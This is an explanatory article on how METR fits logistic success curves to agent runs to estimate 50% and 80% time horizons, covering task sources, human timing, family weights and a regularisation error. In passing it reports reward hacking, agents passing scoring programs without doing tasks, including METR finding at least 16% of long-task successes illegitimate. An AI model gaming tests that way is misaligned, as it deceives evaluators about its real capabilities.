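# Logistic Curve Fitting and Bootstrap Uncertainty in METR's Time-Horizon Method

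## The tasks, human times and runs behind a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. Since March 2025 its best-known measure has been the time horizon, which measures an AI agent's ability in human working time. An agent here means an AI model plus the software that lets it run commands, edit files and use other tools. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The 80% horizon is the human task time at which the predicted success rate is 80%. It is shorter than the 50% horizon because agents do better on short tasks.

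In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon because percentage scores on ordinary benchmarks are hard to compare across tests, and a test stops being useful once agents solve nearly all of it. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts very unequal systems on a single scale. They put GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes.

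METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its current results, describes the time horizon as a measure of task difficulty. It is not the length of time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look up less. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may therefore need far less than eight hours for an eight-hour task. If an agent ran for thirty hours on a task that takes a person ten minutes, the thirty hours would not count towards its horizon.

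Grouping many small tasks together does not make a longer task. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) therefore describes the measure in terms of the serial human labour that an agent can replace at a 50% success rate.

A horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the January note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when agents have to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, formally define the horizon for tasks drawn from a fixed pool. An agent's success curve gives its average probability of success on the pool's tasks at each human time, and the 50% horizon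 is the human time at which that probability is one half. The same agent would have a different curve with a different pool.

### Where the tasks come from

METR's task pool has three sources. The shortest tasks come from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), 66 single-step questions that take a person between one and thirty seconds. In one, the solver picks which of four files most likely contains a password, and one of the options is named "credentials.txt". Others involve filling in a missing word of code or doing arithmetic. METR wrote the questions to rate AI systems from before 2023. It drafted 71 without looking at how any AI performed on them, then dropped those that more than one of the people timed on them had failed.

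HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies most of the rest, at lengths from one minute to thirty hours. Each HCAST task comes with written instructions, any files needed to start, and a program that scores the result. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to write custom graphics processor code that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies, with a target of a thirtyfold gain.

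The third source, RE-Bench, is a set of open-ended research-engineering problems in machine learning, all rated at eight hours. In one, the agent receives a language model with scrambled embeddings (the table of numbers that represents its vocabulary) and must recover as much of the lost performance as it can.

The original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks when it was released in March 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) announced a larger suite of 228. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST. It removed 15 others and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, an agent could easily cheat, or the scoring program had errors. A METR research note (2026) breaks down the new suite by source.

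| | Human time | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
| All tasks | | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | | 14 | 31 |

In November 2026, METR published a new round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Nguyen and Fithian's October reanalysis uses the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1.

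SWAA tasks mostly take humans 2 to 15 seconds and HCAST tasks mostly take more than four minutes, so few tasks fall in between. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this gap limits how well they can measure horizons within it, and they observe a jump in success rates from one side to the other. An estimated horizon of one minute therefore depends largely on the shape of the curve METR fits across the gap.

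Besides being shorter, a SWAA question is a single step, whereas an HCAST task requires the agent to work inside a computer environment. METR staff answered the SWAA questions in a purpose-built web app that timed only how long they took to read and answer each one. HCAST times also include the time people spent getting oriented. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 human attempts and saw that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25 and 75 percent of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. A minute of human time on the shortest tasks is therefore not quite equivalent to a minute on longer ones.

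METR also groups similar tasks into families. In one HCAST family, the agent has to produce a crossword puzzle, which might be 3-by-3 in one task and 5-by-5 in another. An agent that manages the first is more likely than usual to manage the second, so ten crossword tasks provide less information about the agent than ten unrelated tasks would. Time Horizon 1.1 has about 80 families of between one and twenty tasks each, and the 66 SWAA questions fall into only five. METR gives each task in a large family less weight in the fit and resamples whole families when it computes its intervals.

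### How METR sets the human time

For most tasks, METR pays contractors to do the work and times them. The contractors average about five years of experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. On HCAST, they work in the same environment as the agents while METR records their screens and audio, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times.

METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts by multiplying their n times together and taking the nth root. If one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. Completion times tend to have a long tail of slow attempts, which pulls an ordinary average upwards. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better than the ordinary average does. METR estimates in its January note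 that ordinary averages would be about 25 percent higher.

Failed attempts do not count toward a task's human time. For the HCAST tasks in the original suite, METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. Kwa and colleagues justify this because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to an agent. Some lacked the right expertise, some seem to have got bored, and the pay scheme made it worthwhile to give up early and move on to another task. This is a fair reason, but on the longer tasks often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and averaging only the successes leaves out everyone who was still stuck when they stopped. Kwa and colleagues expect that the human times for these tasks may be too short as a result.

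If nobody has tried or finished a task, a researcher estimates the human time, for instance from how long a colleague took while checking the task or from the times of similar tasks. Kwa and colleagues used such estimates for 21 tasks. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, Time Horizon 1.1 uses them for 29 percent of its tasks, or about 66. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

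The fit treats all these figures as exact, although a single timed attempt can easily be off by a factor of two. ErnestScribbler (2026) tries to remove this simplification in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*.

The human times are for people who are new to the job, however skilled they are. In a test on real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours, and someone who knows the project might do it in a fraction of that time.

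### Runs and pass marks

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so METR has it attempt each task several times, in separate runs. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now makes six, according to its results page. The agent works through the task on its own, within limits on time and the amount of text it may process. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended, and change the score where necessary.

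Scoring is automatic, and the fit requires each run to be marked as a success or a failure. Many tasks are already scored this way. Others produce a continuous score, which METR converts to a pass or a fail using a separate threshold for each task. On HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the person being timed also had to reach.

RE-Bench instead gave human experts a fixed eight hours and told them to score as high as possible. A run passes if it reaches the average score of the experts who spent between seven and nine hours. The experts could use AI tools, so this threshold may be somewhat high. Converting scores to pass or fail loses information for both sources, because a run that falls just short of the threshold counts the same as one that achieved nothing.

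### One row of data, and the scales for reading it

The resulting data form a table with one row per run. Nguyen and Fithian list the contents of a row as the agent, the task, the run, whether the run succeeded, and the task's human time. METR's weighting also requires the task's family. The rows below use real tasks and lengths but invented outcomes.

| Agent | Task | Run | Human time (minutes) | Natural log of human time | Success |
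|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pick out the shell script | 1 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 1 |
| A | Convert a data format | 1 | 56 | 4.03 | 1 |
| A | Convert a data format | 2 | 56 | 4.03 | 0 |
| A | Speed up the trading program | 1 | 480 | 6.17 | 0 |

Six runs on each of 228 tasks make 1,368 such rows for one agent. The agent's own working time appears nowhere in them.

The column of logarithms is there because the human times run from one second to thirty hours, a factor of 108,000. On a linear axis, nearly all the tasks would crowd together at the left edge. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so going from 3 seconds to 6 is the same step as going from 4 hours to 8. Every doubling adds 0.69 to the natural log. The scale also suits agents' results. In a regression by Kwa and colleagues, the log of human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in success rates averaged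 over all their agents.

Success needs a change of scale too. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, and a straight line drawn through probabilities will sooner or later leave that range. Odds remove the upper limit. They are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, or four successes for every failure. Taking the natural logarithm then removes the lower limit:

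$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have log-odds of −1.39, 0 and 1.39. The same increase in probability adds more to the log-odds near 0 or 1. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41, while moving from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.50. METR fits a straight line relating the log-odds of success to the log of human time, with the log-odds falling as human time rises.

A time-horizon estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite and how the runs went, so METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each one. If the method works as intended, and the whole exercise were repeated many times with fresh tasks and runs, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. For Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5, METR gives a 50% horizon of 320 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The interval extends 150 minutes below the estimate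 and 409 above it, but the two sides are closer when measured as ratios, a factor of 1.9 below and 2.3 above.

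## Fitting the logistic curve

METR turns one agent's table of runs into a success curve with this formula, where t is a task's human time and p the predicted probability of success:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The fit has to find two numbers, h and β. In log-odds the same formula is a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

At t = h the log-odds are zero and the probability is one half, so h is the agent's 50% horizon. Changing h shifts the curve along the logarithmic time axis without changing its shape. The slope β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as human time increases. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so each doubling of human time divides them by 2^β, which is 2 when β = 1 and about 1.5 when β = 0.6.

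Suppose an agent has h = 120 minutes and β = 0.6. A 15-minute task is one eighth of the horizon, and (1/8)^0.6 is 0.287, so p = 1/1.287, or 78 percent. A 16-hour task is eight times the horizon, and 8^0.6 is 3.48, so p = 1/4.48, or 22 percent. The two probabilities add up to 100 percent because the curve is symmetrical about the horizon on a log scale. The table compares this curve with a steeper one that has the same horizon.

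| Human time | Success if β = 0.6 | Success if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 95% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 78% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 11% |
| 30 hours | 16% | 6% |

The two agents have the same 50% horizon, but the first fails more than one in five 15-minute tasks, while the second fails about one in nine.

Published slopes come in two units. METR's code takes the logarithm of human time to base 2, so its slope is the fall in log-odds of success per doubling of human time. β is that slope divided by ln 2 (0.693), so a β of 0.6 corresponds to a base-2 slope of 0.42. The intercept of the base-2 line is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and the horizon in minutes is 2 raised to the power of the intercept divided by the slope. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, the researcher Jacob Hilton ran METR's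 original code and listed the fitted numbers for 14 agents. Four of them appear here, with the horizons calculated from these fits.

| Agent | Intercept | Base-2 slope | β | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.29 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 1.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 5 minutes |
| o1 | 2.70 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.13 | 0.70 | 1.01 | 60 minutes |

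Across all 14 agents, β ranges from 0.71 to 1.13, while the horizons differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Hilton also converts β into percentage points. At the horizon, where the curve is steepest, each doubling of human time lowers the success rate by about 17 × β points. For β = 0.6 that is about 10 points, which matches the steps from 60 to 50 to 40 percent in the first table.

### How the fit chooses h and β

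Any pair of values for h and β gives a predicted probability for every task in the suite. METR looks for the pair under which the agent's actual results were most probable, by maximising a weighted log-likelihood:

$$\ell = \sum_i w_i \left[\, S_i \ln p_i + (1 - S_i)\ln(1 - p_i) \,\right]$$

Here S is the share of the agent's runs on task i that succeeded, p is the curve's predicted success rate at that task's human time, and w is the task's weight. Every term is zero or negative, and a total closer to zero means a better fit.

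The logarithms penalize overconfident predictions. If the curve gives an agent a 90 percent chance of success on a run and the agent fails, the run adds ln 0.1 = −2.3 to the sum. If the curve gives a 99 percent chance, the failure adds ln 0.01 = −4.6. A steep curve makes many predictions close to 0 and 1, so it scores well only if the agent rarely fails short tasks and rarely completes very long ones. The sum uses the share S instead of a count of runs so that a task METR ran ten times counts no more than one it ran six times.

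The weight w keeps large families of tasks, such as the crossword tasks, from dominating the fit. Each task in a family of n tasks gets weight 1/√n, so the family has total weight √n. A family of 20 tasks counts as much as about 4.5 unrelated tasks, and the 66 SWAA questions, which fall into five families, count as much as at most 18.

The square-root weighting is a compromise between two alternatives that Nguyen and Fithian describe. Equal weights for all tasks aim the fit at a task drawn at random from the suite, while weights of 1/n aim it at a randomly drawn family. If the tasks in a family were exact copies of each other, 1/n would be right, and if they had nothing in common, no correction would be needed. The square root suits cases in between, but the correlation it assumes depends on the size of the family. Four tasks hold as much information as two independent ones if their results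 have a correlation of 0.33, while twenty tasks hold as much as √20 independent ones if the correlation is 0.18. The family weights have little effect on the horizons. In a March 2026 research note on its modelling choices, METR found that dropping them moves the horizons by less than 10 percent.

### A fit small enough to do by hand

Suppose an agent attempts each of five tasks six times. Tasks B and C belong to the same family, so each has a weight of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The other three tasks are each the only one in their family, so each has a weight of 1. Both candidate curves have a horizon of 120 minutes, but one has β = 0.6 and the other has β = 1. The last two columns show each task's contribution to the weighted log-likelihood under the two curves.

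| Task | Human time | Weight | Successes | β = 0.6 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 minutes | 1 | 4 of 6 | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| B | 1 hour | 0.71 | 6 of 6 | −0.36 | −0.29 |
| C | 1 hour | 0.71 | 2 of 6 | −0.55 | −0.61 |
| D | 4 hours | 1 | 2 of 6 | −0.65 | −0.64 |
| E | 16 hours | 1 | 1 of 6 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| Total | | | | −2.69 | −2.81 |

For task A under the shallower curve, the prediction is 0.777 and the observed share is 4/6, so the contribution is (4/6) × ln 0.777 + (2/6) × ln 0.223 = −0.67. The shallower curve fits better overall because of task A. The agent failed two of six runs at this 15-minute task, and the steeper curve gives each such failure a probability of only 11 percent. On the other four tasks combined, the steeper curve fits very slightly better. Ignoring the family weights, the results of all 30 runs together are about twice as probable under the shallower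 curve.

A computer extends this comparison to all possible pairs by adjusting h and β in small steps until no further step raises the total. The starting point doesn't matter because this kind of log-likelihood has a single peak. For these five tasks, the peak is at h = 93 minutes and β = 0.61, with a total of −2.68. That is barely better than the −2.69 for h = 120, so the five tasks provide little evidence for a 93-minute horizon over a 120-minute one.

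Tasks B and C take a person equally long, so the curve gives both the same probability, even though the agent always solves one and mostly fails the other. Real results show the same pattern. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always solves about a third, always fails about a third, and sometimes solves the rest.

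Without weights, the fit would be a true maximum-likelihood fit if runs were independent and each run's probability of success depended only on human time. Nguyen and Fithian show that METR's data are far from meeting this assumption. Using a version of the curve with the same slope for every agent, they calculate that independent runs would all succeed or all fail for about 60 percent of agent-task pairs. In METR's data, the figure is 83 percent. They point out that the curve can still be right as an average over tasks of each length, even though the assumption is wrong for single runs. But six runs at one task give much less information about the curve than single runs at six tasks.

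### Scores between pass and fail

Nothing in the formula requires S to be a share of passes. It could just as well be an average score between 0 and 1, which would keep the information that the pass mark throws away. Kwa and colleagues tried this as a check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon came out at nearly two hours, against about one hour with pass/fail scoring. (They made such checks on a slightly different version of the data, so the scoring may not account for the whole gap.)

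Continuous scoring has one clear advantage for Kwa and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed only about 4 percent of its runs at the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, so pass/fail scoring records almost nothing there, while partial scores show how far the agent got. They kept the pass mark anyway, because averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than matching human performance half the time. If an agent scores 0.5 on every run at a task where the human standard is 0.8, S is 0 with pass/fail scoring but 0.5 with continuous scoring, the same as for an agent that matches the human standard on half its runs. Kwa and colleagues conclude that continuous scoring overstates the horizons of recent agents. It probably overstates growth too, since the long tasks that separate recent agents are more often the ones with partial scores.

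I would add that the two versions answer different questions, so neither can serve as a correction to the other.

### What METR borrowed from exam statistics

The formula comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics that deals with tests and exams. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, introduces it with 200 students who sit a maths exam of 50 questions. The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of ability, because it depends on which questions were on the paper. The two-parameter logistic model, a standard tool of educational testing since the 1960s, therefore estimates the students and the questions together. With students replaced by agents and questions by tasks, it reads:

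$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_{\text{task}}\,(\eta_{\text{agent}} - d_{\text{task}})$$

Here η is the agent's ability and d is the task's difficulty. The two parameters in the name are the task's difficulty and its slope. A task with a large slope sharply separates strong agents from weak ones, while a task where success depends mostly on luck has a slope near zero.

METR changed this model in three ways. It sets the difficulty d to the log of human time instead of estimating it from the agents' results. Ability therefore also becomes the log of a human time, ln h. Each agent, rather than each task, has its own slope. With the difficulties fixed, the agents share no estimated parameters, so METR fits each agent separately.

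Kwa and colleagues list several advantages of this approach. It gives the result directly in minutes, whereas an ordinary ability score has no natural unit and would need converting. An agent's horizon doesn't change when METR adds other agents to the data. METR's model also has far fewer parameters to estimate. For the 26 agents and 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed, the two-parameter model requires estimating 482 numbers (26 abilities, 228 difficulties and 228 slopes), while METR's requires 52. Nguyen and Fithian regard tying ability to an outside scale as the key idea of the time horizon, and they mention the Lexile Framework, which does something similar for reading, as a forerunner.

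The main drawback, as Moss objects, is that the fit treats two tasks with the same human time as equally hard. If twenty agents have all failed a particular one-hour task, the fit for the twenty-first doesn't use that information. Thomas Kwa and Alex Barry, who work on the method at METR, replied to Moss that differences between tasks still affect the fit. All tasks of about an hour influence the curve near one hour, so the curve there is close to their average success rate. Variation in difficulty among tasks of similar length then makes the slope shallower.

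Because each agent has its own slope, the curves of two agents can also cross. Compare the agent from the start of this section, with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.6, with another that has h = 100 minutes and β = 1. The first has the longer 50% horizon, but the second has a higher predicted success rate on every task shorter than about 76 minutes, so an agent with a longer horizon isn't always better. If all agents had the same slope, their ranking would be the same at every task length.

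Kwa and colleagues also leave out two less important parts of item response theory. The first is its measures of how much information each task provides about agents of a given ability, which help in choosing tasks for the suite. The second is the extra parameter that exam models often include for lucky guesses. Some SWAA questions offer four choices, so an agent guessing at random would get about a quarter of them right, but the fitted curve falls towards zero. According to Kwa and colleagues, this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

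### The regularisation mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code did not quite maximise the log-likelihood. It maximised

$$C\,\ell - \beta^2 \qquad \text{with } C = 10$$

The subtracted term is a regularisation penalty, which statisticians use to stop a model with many parameters from fitting noise. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a widely used Python routine, applies such a penalty by default. Its documentation describes C as the "inverse of regularization strength", so a smaller C means a stronger penalty and an infinite C means none.

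METR's penalty grew with the size of the slope, so it pulled β towards zero. A slope of zero would mean that an agent does equally well on one-second and thirty-hour tasks. Nobody believes this of any agent, and METR now says that shrinking the slope towards zero was not well motivated. Shrinking it towards the agents' average slope would be easier to defend, and leads to the shared-slope fit. On the five invented tasks, the penalty lowers β from 0.61 to 0.55 but shortens the horizon only from 93 minutes to 92. In METR's data, it made every curve slightly too shallow, and its effect on the horizon depended on the agent.

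The penalty acts on β alone, so the fit can still adjust h freely until predicted and observed success have the same family-weighted average over the suite. A flatter curve with the same average crosses the original near the middle of the tasks. Flattening therefore hardly changes a horizon near that point, but it lengthens a strong agent's horizon, which lies far to the right, and shortens a weak agent's, which lies to the left.

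A small error in the slope can cause a much larger error in the horizon. Suppose the line pivots at 15 minutes, where a strong agent has log-odds of 2, or an 88 percent chance of success. With a slope of steepness β, the horizon, where the log-odds reach zero, is 15 × e^(2/β) minutes. Lowering β from 0.6 to 0.57 raises the horizon from 420 minutes to 501, so a slope 5 percent too shallow lengthens the horizon by 19 percent.

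METR reports that, as this reasoning predicts, the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak agents and raise those of strong ones, with less effect on those in between, and that it generally lowered 80% horizons. When METR corrected the mistake, the 50% horizons of recent agents fell by up to 20%. Those of earlier agents changed less, although their 80% horizons changed more. METR left the penalty term in the code because that was simpler than removing it, but C is now 100,000, so the term has no practical effect. Slopes from before the correction, including Hilton's, are a little too small.

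A fall of 20 percent is well inside the published intervals, which extend by a factor of about two each way for the strongest agents. But the intervals don't measure this kind of error. They come from refitting the curve to resampled data, and every refit used the same penalty, so resampling could not reveal that the curves were too flat.

### Why the 2025 check did not catch it

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues wrote that their fit was not sensitive to regularisation, referring to the fit of the growth trend. They tried ten combinations of settings, with and without the family weights and with a regularisation parameter between 0.01 and 0.2. The projected date at which AI would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, hardly changed across them.

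That test could not have shown much. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons double every 207 days, so a 20 percent error in every horizon shifts the trend line by about a third of a doubling, or some 67 days. Their 80% interval for the date when horizons reach one month was about two years wide. The penalty also tilted the trend by lowering the horizons of weak agents and raising those of strong ones. But GPT-2's horizon of two seconds and o3's of 110 minutes are nearly twelve doublings apart. Even if the penalty had lowered GPT-2's horizon by 20 percent and raised o3's by 25 percent, it would have changed the growth rate by only 5 or 6 percent, and the interval on the doubling time was roughly plus or minus 19 percent.

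The range of settings may also have been too narrow. If the regularisation parameter was the inverse of C, as is common, then C = 10 corresponds to 0.1 and the check ran from C = 5 to C = 100. Kwa and colleagues would then have compared stronger and weaker penalties, but not tested a fit with almost no penalty.

The mistake also mattered less in 2025. The best agent in the paper had a horizon of under two hours, and the suite had many longer tasks to constrain the right-hand side of its curve. By early 2026, the suite constrained the best agents' curves much less. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours after the correction, and no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. For such an agent, the 50% point depends heavily on the slope fitted to shorter tasks, so a small error in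 β causes a large error in h.

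## Reading off the 50 and 80 percent points

Once METR has h and β for an agent, the horizon at any other success rate follows by algebra. The success curve can be rewritten as 1/p = 1 + (t/h)^β. Subtracting 1 from both sides and solving for t gives the human time at which the predicted success rate is p:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the 50% horizon is h for any slope. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals ¼, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), and its ratio to the 50% horizon depends only on the slope β. The 20% horizon is above h by the same factor, at h × 4^(1/β).

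| β | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the 50% horizon is 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10.1 | 12 minutes |
| 0.8 | 5.7 | 21 minutes |
| 1 | 4.0 | 30 minutes |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 48 minutes |

The 80% horizon is most sensitive to β when the slope is shallow. Lowering β from 1.5 to 1 shortens the horizon from 48 minutes to 30, and the smaller drop from 1 to 0.6 shortens it by another 18 minutes, to 12.

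The formula also works in reverse. Anyone who has both horizons can recover the slope, because β = ln 4 / ln(h₅₀/h₈₀).

### Claude Opus 4.6 and its rivals

METR's March 2026 research note gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. The 80% figure includes an adjustment for errors in the human times that raises it by 9 percent, so the unadjusted figure is about 70 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, also gives about 70 minutes. The 50% horizon is 10.3 times the unadjusted 80% horizon, so β = ln 4 / ln 10.3 = 1.386/2.33, or just under 0.6.

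The slope is so shallow that the curve still predicts 37 percent success at 30 hours, the length of the longest task in the suite. The 20 percent horizon would be 123 hours, but the suite has no tasks long enough to test the curve below 37 percent.

The next table lists the horizons that Metavert quotes and the slopes they imply. These horizons all come from Time Horizon 1.1 and predate the November measurements by Kinniment and colleagues.

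| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 | 0.75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 | 0.80 |

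METR warns that 50% horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, which covers the last row.

Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the estimated 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini has the longer estimated 80% horizon. Their curves cross at a human time of about two and a quarter hours, where both have a predicted success rate of 73 percent. The data don't establish which 80% horizon is longer, though, since the intervals are 27 to 170 minutes for Opus and 52 to 159 minutes for Gemini.

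Crossing curves can also mislead people who summarise the frontier. Metavert reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 gave the best public agents a 50 percent time horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 1.5 hours. Judging by the table, the first figure belongs to Opus 4.6 and the second to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a slope calculated from the two would not describe either agent.

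### Why the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement

METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so every task in the suite influences both horizons. As a result, an agent that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, an odd effect that METR describes in its January note on limitations.

In the previous section's example of five invented tasks, the agent passed one of its six runs at the 16-hour task. Suppose it had passed two or three instead, and all its other results stayed the same.

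| Runs passed at the 16-hour task | β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 0.61 | 93 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 2 of 6 | 0.42 | 132 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 3 of 6 | 0.26 | 266 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

One extra success at a 16-hour task halves the 80% horizon, even though the agent did no worse on any task. The extra success raises the right-hand end of the fitted log-odds line, which flattens the line and lowers its left-hand end. With 228 tasks instead of five, a single run has a much smaller effect, but in the same direction.

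Cheating that reviewers miss would work the same way. According to Metavert, METR found on review that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Counting such runs as successes would lengthen an agent's 50% horizon but could well shorten its 80% horizon.

Results on easy tasks also affect the 50% horizon. In its March note, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every run at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed record is strictly better than the real one. With fewer failures on short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and fell to 50 percent at a shorter task length.

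For the same reason, the 50% horizon need not be the task length at which an agent succeeded half the time. shash42 (2025) points out in *How to game the METR plot* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60 percent of its runs at tasks of one to two hours, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. The agent failed every run at tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. With a 60-minute horizon and a slope of about 1, as in Hilton's fit, the curve predicts 41 percent success in the middle of the first range and 26 percent in the middle of the second. The curve is too low in the first range and too high in the second because two parameters can't produce a sudden drop.

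The 80% horizon can move much more than the 50% horizon, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first figures for the model, 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. On the larger suite, METR's figures were 320 minutes and, according to Kwa, 42 minutes. After the regularisation fix, they were about 294 and 49 minutes. The 50% horizon stayed within 11 percent of its first value, while the 80% horizon rose by 80 percent as the implied slope went from 0.58 to 0.77.

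An unchanged 80% horizon is poor evidence that a newer model hasn't improved on short tasks, because gains on long tasks make the slope shallower, which can hide gains on short ones. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as for older AI models and concluded that Opus 4.5 "mainly shines on longer tasks". GPT-5, released a few months earlier, did have nearly the same 80% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives it as 25 minutes, and the 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes.

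So why does METR keep such a simple curve? Kwa, who wrote METR's January note, would in fact prefer a spline, a flexible curve made of smooth pieces, constrained so that predicted success never rises with task length. Kwa gives four reasons for not having used one:

- The 80% horizon began as an afterthought, a check on the robustness of the 50% results.
- METR wanted a method that people could easily understand.
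- The suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.
- Reproducing the whole analysis takes around 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the intervals, and anything more elaborate would run more slowly.

The third reason is the most serious. The first is much weaker now that outside readers use the 80% horizon to decide how much work to hand to an agent, as Metavert recommends. Nguyen and Fithian partly overcome the shortage of tasks by fitting a single spline shared by all 26 agents, instead of fitting one for each agent.

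### What "half the time" mixes together

An agent with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours might have an even chance of solving each two-hour task, or it might always solve half of those tasks and never solve the rest. The success curve is the same in both cases because it averages over tasks.

METR places real agents between these extremes. In its GPT-5 example, the model always succeeds on roughly a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Suppose it passes half its runs on the mixed third. Its average success rate is then 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, as the horizon implies. But two runs at the same task would have the same outcome five times in six, whereas two coin tosses agree half the time.

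This matters to anyone who can check an agent's work and ask it to try again. With three attempts per task, an agent with an independent 50 percent chance of success on each attempt would solve 87.5 percent of the tasks. An agent that followed the GPT-5 pattern would solve 62.5 percent, and no number of attempts would get it past 67 percent.

Two agents with the same 80% horizon could differ greatly in how predictable their failures are. At that task length, one might fail any given task one time in five, while the other always fails the same fifth of the tasks. A user who knows which tasks the second agent fails can work around them.

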